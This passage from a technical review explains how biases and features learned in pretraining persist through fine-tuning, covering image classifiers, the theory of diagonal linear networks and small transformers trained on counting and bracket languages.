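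Salman and colleagues also looked for biases that ImageNet already contains. A network trained on ImageNet tends to predict "chainlink fence" when a chain-like pattern is overlaid on a photograph, and a round yellow shape shifts its predictions towards "tennis ball". They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories that include neither fences nor tennis balls, and then overlaid the patterns on the test pictures. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories, while those of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 were spread almost evenly across the ten.

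This last comparison is less well controlled than the others, because the network trained only on CIFAR-10 saw no ImageNet pictures at all, rather than all of them except the fences. The bias can therefore be traced only to ImageNet pretraining in general. Pretraining another network on ImageNet without the fence category would test whether those pictures are responsible.

### Overwriting the bias with new data

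Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that biases transfer, but they were more optimistic about removing them. They pretrained one network to tell men from women on CelebA, which gave it strong gender features, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. Their measure of bias was a difference in false alarms:

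false-positive gap = share of women without the attribute whom the network credits with it − the same share for men

The network with the gender history was more biased than every control for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The history mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. So whether the network relied on the gender feature from its first task depended partly on the new task.

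Pretraining also mattered less as the fine-tuning set grew. The gap between the gender network and the control closed at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky then tested whether a developer could keep the accuracy of a pretrained network without its bias. They fine-tuned MoCo, a publicly available network pretrained without labels, on 1,024 images to detect bags under the eyes. In the test images, women made up 20% of the people with this attribute. The researchers varied that percentage in the fine-tuning images while keeping the total numbers of men and women equal.

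| Women among fine-tuning faces with bags under the eyes | Accuracy score (AUC) | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random face with the attribute than to a random face without it. Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by 41% without reducing accuracy. This version of the experiment assumes the developer can collect new images. When Wang and Russakovsky instead gave more weight to some of the existing images, the same change cut the gap from −0.45 to −0.34, and accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.886. With only 128 fine-tuning images, reducing the gap took larger changes.

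The 41% is a reduction in total bias, not just inherited bias. At the 20% setting, the network also learns from the fine-tuning images to associate bags under the eyes with men, so an unknown part of the −0.46 comes from those images. The result shows that new data can offset the total bias, whatever its source. This may be enough for a developer who only wants a fairer classifier, but it doesn't show that the old gender feature has gone.

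Wang and Russakovsky found the same pattern with *under-representation*, where the first task lacks one variety of a category. For example, a network might have to detect light hair after pretraining on blond hair but not brown. For 12 such pairs of varieties, they compared networks pretrained on one variety with networks pretrained on the other, after fine-tuning them on 128 images with equal numbers of both. When tested on a variety, networks pretrained on it scored 0.124 higher in AUC on average than those pretrained on the other.

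When the neglected variety made up only 10% of the positive examples in fine-tuning, raising its share to 30% closed the gap in 6 of the 12 pairs. With 1,024 images, it closed the gap in 8. A similar test used household objects from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse photo collection. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on more geographically diverse pictures. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20% increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. A small change in the new data therefore mattered more than the first task, though the first task may still have mattered, since the other network would presumably have improved too.

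### Why the two results are compatible

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze most of the network. Freezing explains part of the difference, since in the yellow-square experiments the same corrective images removed the bias from a fully trained network but not from a frozen one.

The content of the new images also matters. Several of the biases that survived in fully trained networks involved something the new images never showed, such as people or chain patterns. If a feature never varies in the new data, the data provide no training signal to change how the network uses it. Wang and Russakovsky used fine-tuning images that always included both men and women, so relying on gender produced errors that training could correct. They also added more of the examples that produced such errors.

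The age classifier doesn't fit this explanation as well, because its gender bias survived balanced data and training of every layer. This may be because its new task was the same as its old one. It began fine-tuning with features that already predicted age partly from gender, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's networks had never learned to detect bags under the eyes before fine-tuning. The studies also had different aims. Salman and colleagues tested whether any difference between the histories remained, while Wang and Russakovsky tried to reduce the total bias to an acceptable level, which a network can reach even if its history still has some effect.

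### Clean data and the route between two networks

Developers often try to remove a shortcut by fine-tuning on a small set of images that don't contain it. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box whose position revealed the category. They pretrained networks with the box in 60% to 90% of the images, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it.

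They tested the resulting networks on four kinds of picture: with no box, with the box in its usual place, with the box in a random place, and with the box in its usual place for one category but on a picture from another. For the last kind, an answer counted as correct if it matched the box's category rather than the picture's. A network that ignores the box should score about the same on the first three kinds and the 10% expected from guessing on the last. The table gives the accuracies for networks pretrained with the box on 80% of pictures.

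| Fine-tuning method | No box | Usual box | Random box | Usual box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Final layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a small rate, the fine-tuned network followed the box rather than the picture 91% of the time. It scored about as well on clean pictures as the network trained with the altered method, so a developer who tested only on clean pictures would not notice the difference.

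Lubana and colleagues could attribute this to pretraining without a control network, because the link between position and category was arbitrary and the fine-tuning pictures had no boxes. The network could only have learned the code from its first task.

Freezing all but the final layer left the network less reliant on the box than training the whole network at either learning rate, the reverse of what Salman and colleagues found with the yellow square. This is probably because the categories stayed the same here, so training the whole network could keep the old final layer, which already linked box positions to categories, whereas retraining only that layer on clean pictures disrupts the link.

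To explain why ordinary fine-tuning changes so little, Lubana and colleagues treat all the weights of a network as the coordinates of a single point. One can then draw a straight line from the pretrained network to the fine-tuned one and build the networks that lie along it:

weights(t) = (1 − t) × pretrained weights + t × fine-tuned weights, with t between 0 and 1

Two networks are *linearly connected* if all the networks along the line between them perform well on the original data. If performance gets worse in between, there is a barrier. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different properties of the input if they are separated by a barrier that remains however one reorders their interchangeable neurons. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

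Fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate usually produced no barrier, and the network still responded to altered pictures much as it had before. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that ignored the box, but it can also destroy the useful features that pretraining was meant to provide.

The exception was a network pretrained with the box on every picture. It had learned only the box, so it had to find a new solution on clean pictures, and it did so even with a small learning rate. Total reliance on a shortcut can therefore be easier to remove than partial reliance, because a network that has also learned something useful about the pictures can fit the new data without giving up the shortcut.

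The altered method, *connectivity-based fine-tuning*, pushes the network away from its old solution. It trains the network to do three things:

1. Classify the clean pictures correctly.
2. Create a barrier, by raising the error on pictures with the box at random points along the line to the pretrained network, up to a fixed limit.
3. Represent each category in nearly the same way with and without the box, by bringing the average activations for the two sets of pictures together.

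The barrier moves the network towards a different solution, and the third requirement steers it to one that ignores the box. This worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 but only partly on a harder version with 100 categories. When 80% of the pretraining pictures had the box, the network still followed the box on the wrong picture 27.9% of the time, compared with 90.5% after ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate. The method also requires labelled pictures that contain the shortcut, so a developer has to know what the shortcut is before removing it.

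### When the old shortcut gives the right answer

A shortcut is a bias only if it leads to errors on the new task. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations in the reuse of pre-trained models*, trained a network to tell dogs from cats with about 94% accuracy, then applied it to other pairs of objects without retraining. It did very well at telling camels from beds and cattle from beds, but slightly worse than guessing at telling coffee from coins or coffee from bread.

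Mohamud and Brink chose the pairs with beds because people tend to photograph dogs, camels and cattle outdoors, and cats and beds indoors. If the network relied on the setting, the same feature that might make it mistake a dog on a sofa for a cat would help it recognise a camel. But cattle also look more like dogs than beds do, and some of the cats may have been lying on beds. Testing the network on camels and beds with swapped backgrounds would distinguish these explanations.

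In a more controlled experiment, they placed two digits side by side, trained a network to read the left digit, and then retrained only its final layer to read the right one. They varied the correlation between the two digits from 0 to 1, and the network read the right digit better when the correlation was higher. With perfect correlation, the network had already learned to use the right digit as a clue to the left.

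With no correlation, a simple network correctly identified roughly half of the right-hand digits when both were handwritten. If the frozen layers had discarded the right-hand digit, the network could only have guessed, with 10% accuracy. Mohamud and Brink attribute the result to the random weights with which training starts. These weights pass on some information about the whole picture, and learning to read the left-hand digit does not erase all of it. Successful reuse of a frozen network therefore does not prove that the first task built the feature. A researcher has to compare the pretrained network with an untrained one to show that.

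### From objects to written words

Hannagan and colleagues taught an image network to read, and it is the nearest artificial counterpart to how children recycle object vision for reading. The network learned 1,000 written words in varying positions, sizes, fonts and cases, according to *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), a summary by CEA, the French research organisation behind the work. They compared two versions of the network, one with all units of a late layer connected to the word outputs and one with only some connected. The restricted version better reproduced the properties of the brain's word area. Its word units responded to particular letters at particular places in a word, or to pairs of letters.

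Very few such units existed before the network learned to read. In the follow-up experiments by Agrawal and Dehaene, networks trained only on pictures had an average of 4.2 units in a late layer that preferred a given script to other images. Networks that had also learned to read had between 40 and 100. Both groups trained for equally long, so the additional units came from learning words. Accuracy on pictures fell only from 36.8% to 36.4%, but the training included pictures throughout, which would have protected the old skill.

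This is good evidence that a network trained to recognize objects can be retrained to recognize words with little loss of performance. It isn't evidence of an inherited bias, because the networks that learned to read and those that didn't had the same first task. CEA's summary also doesn't report a test of whether the network confuses mirrored letters.

An origin comparison could test for this directly. Developers often flip training pictures left to right at random to add variety, as both Salman and colleagues and Wang and Russakovsky did. A flipped picture keeps its label, so the network learns to ignore the difference, much as the visual system does with a tiger seen from either side. A researcher could pretrain one network with flips and one without, teach both to read unflipped words, and compare how often they confuse *b* with *d*. If the network pretrained with flips confused them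 more often than the other network, but was no more likely to confuse *b* with *p*, the top-to-bottom mirror image of *b*, it would have inherited the mirror rule from its first task.

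## A linear network in which the influence of the first task can be calculated

The experiments on image classifiers measured how much of an old bias survived in particular networks, but gave no formula for predicting it. Such a formula exists for a much simpler kind of network, the *diagonal linear network*. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives the solution this network reaches in fine-tuning and shows how it depends on pretraining. The network is far too simple to classify photographs, but it has two layers, and fine-tuning can reuse what the first layer learned.

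### Two weights for every input

A linear network multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results:

output = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_D x_D

Each input number x_d is one *dimension*, which we can treat as one feature, such as the amount of grass in a picture. In a diagonal linear network, each number passes through a hidden weight w and then an output weight v, so its effect on the output is the product of the two. Every dimension has two such routes, one that adds to the output and one that subtracts from it:

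β_d = v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻

The network learns a dimension faster when its hidden weight w is large, because the output depends on the product of w and v. A larger w makes training change v faster and increases the effect of each change on the output. Pretraining leaves large hidden weights on the dimensions it used, so the network learns those dimensions faster on the next task.

Anguita and colleagues train the network as follows:

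1. All weights start at the same values in both routes, so every β_d is zero.
2. The network trains on the first task until it makes no errors on the training data.
3. The experimenter keeps the hidden weights, but replaces the two in each dimension with their sum, and resets every output weight to the same value γ. The network's output is now zero again for any input.
4. The network trains on the new task until it makes no errors on that data either.

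Only the hidden weights carry anything over from the first task.

### The penalty that pretraining places on features

If the new task has fewer examples than the input has dimensions, many different sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Anguita and colleagues proved that training with very small steps reaches the set with the lowest total penalty Q:

Q = q(β₁, k₁) + q(β₂, k₂) + … + q(β_D, k_D)

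q(z, k) = (√k / 4) × [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) × arcsinh(2z/√k)]

k_d = [2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)) + γ²]²

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the weight that the new solution gives to a dimension.
- b_d is the weight β_d that the network had learned on dimension d by the end of pretraining.
- k_d determines how expensive it is to use dimension d. A larger k_d makes it cheaper.
- c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, w² + v².
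- λ compares the two layers before pretraining. It equals (w² − v²)/c, so it is 1 if all the initial weight is in the hidden layer and −1 if it is all in the output layer.
- γ is the value to which the experimenter resets the output weights.
- arcsinh is a function that rises almost in a straight line near zero and then flattens out like a logarithm.

(The derivation in the appendix gives 2γ² where the theorem has γ², but this makes no difference when γ is zero, as in the examples below.) The penalty describes the solution that ordinary training reaches, and isn't added to the training itself.

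The first task enters the formula only through b_d. To see how much it matters, take c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, and suppose the new solution puts a weight of 1 on a dimension that pretraining used at strength 1:

√k = 2 × 0.01 × (1 + √(1 + 100²)) = 2.02

penalty = 0.505 × (1 − 1.407 + 0.866) = 0.23

For a dimension that pretraining did not use, b_d is zero:

√k = 2 × 0.01 × (1 + 1) = 0.04

penalty = 0.01 × (1 − 50.01 + 230.26) = 1.81

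The old feature is about eight times cheaper than the new one.

### When the new data leave a choice

A feature that is easy to reuse can let the network learn the new task from fewer examples, and it is not a bias in itself. It becomes a problem when two explanations fit the new data equally well and the one based on that feature is wrong.

Suppose the new training pictures show only cows in meadows and horses in stables. The network receives two inputs, background and body shape, each coded as +1 for the value that goes with cows and −1 for the value that goes with horses. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these pictures perfectly. Among these pairs, the penalty is lowest when a small increase in either weight would raise the penalty by the same amount. The penalty on a weight z has slope ½ arcsinh(2z/√k), so the two slopes are equal when each weight is proportional to its √k. If the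 first task used the background at strength 1 and ignored shape, the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight is 2.02 to 0.04, and the background gets 98% of the total.

Now compare this network, A, with a network B whose first task used shape and ignored the background. Both train on the same new pictures, then see a horse in a meadow, with the background at +1 and the shape at −1:

output of A = 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so it answers "cow"

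output of B = 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so it answers "horse"

This is an origin comparison done by arithmetic. A's mistake is an inherited bias, and the hidden weight on the background carries it.

Adding one picture of a horse in a meadow to the new training set would remove the bias. The two weights would still have to add up to 1, but the shape weight would also have to exceed the background weight by 1, so the background weight would have to be 0 and the shape weight 1, whatever the network learned before. Wang and Russakovsky found a less extreme version of this effect in image classifiers. With thousands of dimensions and few examples, many sets of weights would still fit after adding a single picture, and the penalty would still determine which one the network learned.

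### Lazy and rich learning

Researchers distinguish *lazy* learning, in which the hidden features hardly change and the network fits the data by recombining them, from *rich* learning, in which training reshapes the features to suit the task. In a diagonal linear network trained on a single task, lazy learning finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and rich learning finds the one with the smallest sum of the weights' absolute values. Ten weights of 0.1 have a sum of squares of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1, so lazy learning tends to spread a solution over many features. The sum of absolute values is 1 in both cases, so rich learning lacks this bias toward spreading, and it tends to settle on a few features.

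Anguita and colleagues describe fine-tuning with two quantities. The *ℓ-order* is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the new weight grows by 1%. It is 2 for a squared penalty and 1 for an absolute one. *Pretraining dependence* is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained weight b_d grows by 1%. It ranges from 0, where the first task makes no difference, to −1, where doubling b_d halves the penalty. The table gives both quantities and the two penalties at several values of λ, for the dimension that pretraining used in the example above.

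| λ | Penalty, used dimension | Penalty, unused dimension | Ratio | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.48 | 12.2 | 1.96 | −0.95 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 1.81 | 7.8 | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| −0.9 | 1.04 | 2.95 | 2.8 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| −0.99 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 1.9 | 1.23 | −0.23 |

As λ falls, the network depends less on its first task and becomes more selective about features. At λ = −1, the factor (1 + λ) is zero, so k_d is γ⁴ for every dimension and does not depend on the pretrained weight. A network with any other first task would therefore reach the same solution.

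A developer might want a network that makes full use of its old features and also picks out only the few it needs, with a dependence of −1 and an ℓ-order of 1. Anguita and colleagues proved that this is impossible, because the two numbers always add up to at least 1. They describe four regimes within this limit:

| Regime | Penalty | How to reach it | New task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | sum of absolute weights | λ near −1, γ near 0 | one that needs a few new features |
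| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | sum of squared weights, each divided by the size of the old weight | tiny c, λ near 1 | one that needs the same features as the first task |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | sum of squared weights | very large c or γ | none of these three |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | in between | intermediate λ | one that needs only some of the old features |

Very large initial weights nearly eliminate the first task's influence on the network because they are much larger than what pretraining adds. For example, if c is 100 and the weight learned in pretraining is 1, k_d is almost the same as for an unused dimension.

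The trade-off extends a result from *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023), where the two numbers add up to exactly 1 when λ and γ are zero and c shrinks to zero. Lippl and Lindsey also identified the rich but dependent regime, which they call *nested feature selection*, and found that shrinking all the weights after pretraining can move a network into it. In diagonal linear networks, they found that training on two tasks in sequence produced a stronger preference for reusing features than training on both at once.

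Anguita and colleagues needed to predict errors on new data to find out which tasks suit each regime. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not mathematically rigorous in general, and trained diagonal linear networks to check the predictions. They also studied pretraining with too little data to learn the first task properly. With very little data, λ hardly mattered, because the network had learned too little in pretraining to reuse. With somewhat more, a negative λ could help even when both tasks needed the same features, because the network could then correct what it had learned imperfectly.

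### Merging the two routes

By adding up the two hidden weights, the experimenter removes the network's preference for the sign each feature had in pretraining, so the theory cannot show how this old bias would affect the new task. In the example with λ = 0, learning a positive weight of 1 in pretraining leaves a hidden weight of about 1 on the adding route and only 0.005 on the subtracting route. Without the merging, the network could quickly learn another positive weight on this dimension but would be slow to learn a negative one. Anguita and colleagues acknowledge this preference in a footnote. They removed it so that it would not obscure the effect of sharing features.

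The preference that Lippl and Lindsey removed is itself relevant to inherited bias. With that preference, a network that had learned to treat grass as evidence for one label would more easily learn to treat grass as evidence for a new label than as evidence against it. Lippl and Lindsey regard the need for merging as a peculiarity of diagonal linear networks, so it is unclear how far such a preference would carry over to ordinary networks.

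Merging also explains why none of the first task's influence remains at λ = −1. The hidden weights start at zero, and learning a weight of 1 in the first task moves them to about 0.70 on one route and −0.70 on the other. Merging cancels these changes because they add up to zero.

### Tests on larger networks

Anguita and colleagues tested whether the same settings matter in ResNet-18, the convolutional network from the yellow-square experiments. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two. They repeated this with 50 random choices of categories. To imitate a negative λ, they multiplied the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network by a factor below 1. This improved accuracy on the new categories, although the differences between individual factors were not always consistent or statistically significant.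 Larger initial weights throughout the network reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts, and starting fine-tuning with smaller weights in the final layer helped with intermediate amounts of data.

The benefit of smaller early layers persisted when they pretrained on 60 categories instead of 98, used a different training algorithm, or fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers. After fine-tuning, the last layer also varied along fewer directions, most of which were already present before fine-tuning. One would expect this if the network had kept a selection of its pretrained features.

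They also pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on *modular arithmetic*, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 33, for example, 30 + 5 gives 2. Pretraining covered addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning then used one of nine moduli: the same three, three that share a prime factor with them (55, 87 and 97), or three that don't (49, 127 and 169). Across 25 runs per setting, smaller initial weights in the first layer generally led to lower errors. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, which suggests that the network was reusing something specific to the old factors. (The text gives the new task as addition, but a caption gives it as multiplication.)

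These experiments support the theory's claim that the balance between layers affects reuse. But they measured accuracy and the number of directions in the representation, and did not test whether a planted shortcut survived. ResNets and transformers also mix features in ways that a diagonal linear network cannot, and Anguita and colleagues did not control how many features the old and new photographs shared. The exact eight-to-one discount therefore doesn't apply to a real image classifier.

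### Features that the new data never show

As the image experiments suggested, an old bias can also survive because the new data never show the misleading feature. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, analysed this case mathematically. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, restate the result for a linear model with two inputs, a misleading feature x₁ and a useful feature x₂:

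output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input:

change in w₁ = −(learning rate) × 2 × (output − correct answer) × x₁

If x₁ is zero in every new example, the change to its weight is always zero. A pretrained weight of 0.5 will still be 0.5 after a million steps, and it will affect the output as soon as the feature reappears. The new data are *orthogonal* to the old weight, meaning they have no component in its direction. However, some training methods shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would gradually remove the old weight even if the feature never appeared.

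In the setup that Anguita and colleagues use, by contrast, resetting the output weights sets the old feature's influence to zero, and it stays there if the feature never appears in the new data. The large hidden weight remains but has no effect until a later task uses the feature. So it matters whether a developer keeps the old output layer or replaces it. Salman and colleagues found that in deep networks, even a new output layer does not guarantee protection. One possible reason is that features overlap, so a new output layer that learns to use one feature may also pick up another.

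*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies the same kind of network, but keeps the weights from pretraining instead of resetting the output to zero. It examines when fine-tuning can benefit from these weights without also learning misleading features.

The orthogonality argument implies that putting the misleading feature back into the new data can help, as it did with the yellow square. If only pictures of lighters contain flames, Xue and colleagues blend some of those pictures into the pictures in every other category, so that a flame no longer indicates a lighter. They tested the method on online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, after removing all the non-toxic comments that mentioned one demographic group. The classifier was right 62.8% of the time on the group of comments where it did worst, compared with 18.4%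 for the best competing method.

New data can also add their own shortcut. Roh and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to attend to backgrounds and, after training on pictures of mostly white ducks, may end up relying on both the background and the colour white. When they fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products, it did worse on unfamiliar data than either the original model or a model trained only on the new data. The fine-tuned model may have combined the faults of both, or fine-tuning may have damaged useful features.

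A feature that does appear in the data can also persist. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) examines networks with one hidden layer that learn an easy shortcut before a harder, more reliable signal. In its experiments, the networks kept the shortcut after learning the signal, and separate groups of neurons handled the two. This shows that a network can learn a more reliable feature without losing a less reliable one, although these networks were trained in a single stage, so the shortcut was not a bias inherited from an earlier task.

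### Learning a missing feature without losing the old ones

Developers often want to keep old features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a missing feature while leaving the old ones intact. The network has one hidden layer of *ReLU* neurons, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. The correct answers depend on m + 1 features. The network learned m of them in pretraining, one per neuron, and the last neuron starts with tiny weights pointing in a random direction.

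In *two-timescale fine-tuning*, the output weights learn much faster than the hidden weights. Developers often use a milder version to protect pretrained features. In the proof, the output weights adjust instantly to whatever the hidden neurons currently compute. Each neuron then changes direction at a speed inversely proportional to the squared length of its weight vector. For the same error signal, a weight vector of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. The new neuron can therefore learn the missing feature before the old neurons have moved noticeably.

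The number of examples this requires grows in proportion to d, the number of inputs, regardless of how many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to m × d. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles to one another, that d is large compared with m², and that the network learned the old features perfectly during pretraining.

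Boursier and Flammarion relaxed the first of these assumptions in an experiment with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Training all layers at the same rate fitted the training data almost perfectly but damaged the old features, and the network did worse on fresh data. Training the output layer first and then the whole network only delayed the damage. Two-timescale training took longer but caused almost no damage. It was one of the two best methods on fresh data, along with penalising the hidden weights for moving away from their pretrained values.

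In this setup, every old feature is part of the correct solution, so preserving them all does no harm. Early in fine-tuning, however, their output weights move away from the correct values to compensate for the missing feature, and the weights return only as the new neuron learns that feature. If training stops too soon, the old features will still be partly compensating for the missing one.

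## Small transformers whose first task is chosen by the experimenter

The formula for the diagonal linear network doesn't cover transformers, but an experimenter can train a small transformer many times on a first task defined by a few lines of code. The experimenter then knows exactly what the network had to learn first, and can change that task to make an origin comparison and look inside the network for what remains of the first task.

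### Counting one letter, then another

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied such models in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They made some with Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. They trained others on strings from a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, a set of rules that generates a string from a starting symbol by repeatedly replacing symbols with randomly chosen permitted options. Markers at the start of each string specified the task, such as counting a particular letter.

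In the main experiment, pretraining included questions about how often *a*, *b* or *c* occurred in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count only *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, which allowed a shortcut:

answer = number of *a*s + 1

For a string with three *a*s and four *b*s, the shortcut gives 4, which is correct. For a string with three *a*s and one *b*, it still gives 4, but the correct answer is 1.

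Whether a model relied on the shortcut depended on its pretraining. When only 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining concerned *b*, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings that fitted the shortcut, because it used the count it already had instead of counting the *b*s. When 10% or 30% of the questions concerned *b*, the model learned to count the *b*s properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings did not fit the shortcut. The fine-tuning was the same in both cases, so the extra wrong counts are an inherited bias.

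### An old ability under a thin change

Jain and colleagues propose that the biased model still counts the *a*s as before, and that fine-tuning adds a small change, which they call a *wrapper*, that converts this count into the new answer. To find the wrapper, they searched the fine-tuned models for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. After fine-tuning with a learning rate one-hundredth of the pretraining average, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*s and lowered accuracy on the new task. The ability probably survived fine-tuning, because even though the search used the old task to choose the neurons, deleting so few is unlikely to build a counting procedure from nothing.

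Two other tests gave consistent results. A linear probe could still recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's activations, although less well when the learning rate was ten times higher and questions about *b* had been rare in pretraining. In the Tracr models, where the original procedure is known exactly, attention stayed on the *a*s after fine-tuning on *b* unless the learning rate was high and the fine-tuning strings contained no shortcut.

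Jain and colleagues also retrained the models to count *a*. Models whose pretraining had often included counting *b* recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those whose pretraining had rarely included it took about 3,000. A comparison model pretrained to count *b* needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and learned only at the higher learning rate. Models whose fine-tuning had involved the shortcut therefore recovered more slowly than those that had not needed it, though still faster than the comparison model.

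A more realistic test used language models trained on simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The most effective suppression method at the higher learning rate reduced twists to 12% of stories, but the share rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on about 16 stories.

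Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on something that seems unrelated. The story experiment supports only part of this, because the researchers explicitly retrained the model to write twists. The experiment does show that a model can stop doing something without losing the ability to do it.

### Brackets before English

A first task can also leave a network with a useful preference. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained language models on strings of symbols before training them on English web text. Researchers call this extra first stage *pre-pretraining*. The strings came from four formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules:

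| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | one type of bracket, every bracket closed | `( ( ) )` |
| k-Dyck | several types, properly nested | `( { } )` |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | several types, pairs may cross | `( { ) }` |
| Copy | a string followed by its exact repetition | `1 2 3 1 2 3` |

Hu and colleagues predicted that a language would help if it had hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and transformers could learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings. In theory, 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions, k-Dyck meets only the first, and Copy meets neither. With a model of 160 million weights and about 665 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, k-Shuffle Dyck helped most and Copy didn't help at all, as predicted. But k-Dyck came second, ahead of 1-Dyck, so the two conditions don't fully explain the ranking.

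The useful dose was small. K-Shuffle Dyck worked best with 500 training steps, and longer training on any of the helpful languages eventually made the model worse at English. Random strings made it worse too. So did imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that reproduced how often short sequences of symbols occurred but not the bracket rule, at least in comparison with the real thing. In a model with a billion weights, k-Shuffle Dyck reduced the total number of tokens needed to reach the same prediction error from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion:

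saving = 1 − 1.10 / 1.63 ≈ 33%

Hu and colleagues also used BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Training on each of the four formal languages improved the smaller model's score, but an extra stage of training on English did not.

To test whether the model used the same parts for English as for brackets, they searched the bracket-trained model for a half of its attention heads that could handle brackets with little loss in performance. They then trained the full model on English and ablated all the other heads. The remaining network did better on English and on BLiMP than networks that kept a random half of the heads or the other half. It did worse than the full network, more so on word forms than on syntax and meaning.

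This is good evidence that the heads had a role before English and still matter for it. It doesn't establish that the benefit of training on brackets comes through them. The first heads a network learns to use may become its most important heads, whatever the first task is. One could test this by running the same search after a first stage of English and checking whether the heads it finds remain equally important.

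The preference counts as inherited because networks given the same English training without the bracket stage score differently. It helps because similar solutions work for both tasks. A closing bracket depends on an opening bracket some distance back, much as "are" depends on "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet are". Where English requires a different solution, the same preference can hurt performance, and scores on some parts of BLiMP did fall.

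### How robust is the benefit?

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment in six European languages, with two tokenizers and three random seeds. Across the 48 combinations of language, bracket rule and tokenizer tested on their smallest models, bracket training helped in all three runs for 20, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed effects for 22. English did much better than average, with gains in all three runs for seven of its eight combinations. The original finding therefore holds for small English models, but in other settings a single run could easily show an effect in the wrong direction.

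The benefit of a first task can also depend on the starting weights. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) introduced a first task based on grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and reported that it prepared models for English better than English text did. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error. They then reduced the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This change alone improved the model trained without the first task by 9.0%, and the advantage of the grids disappeared.

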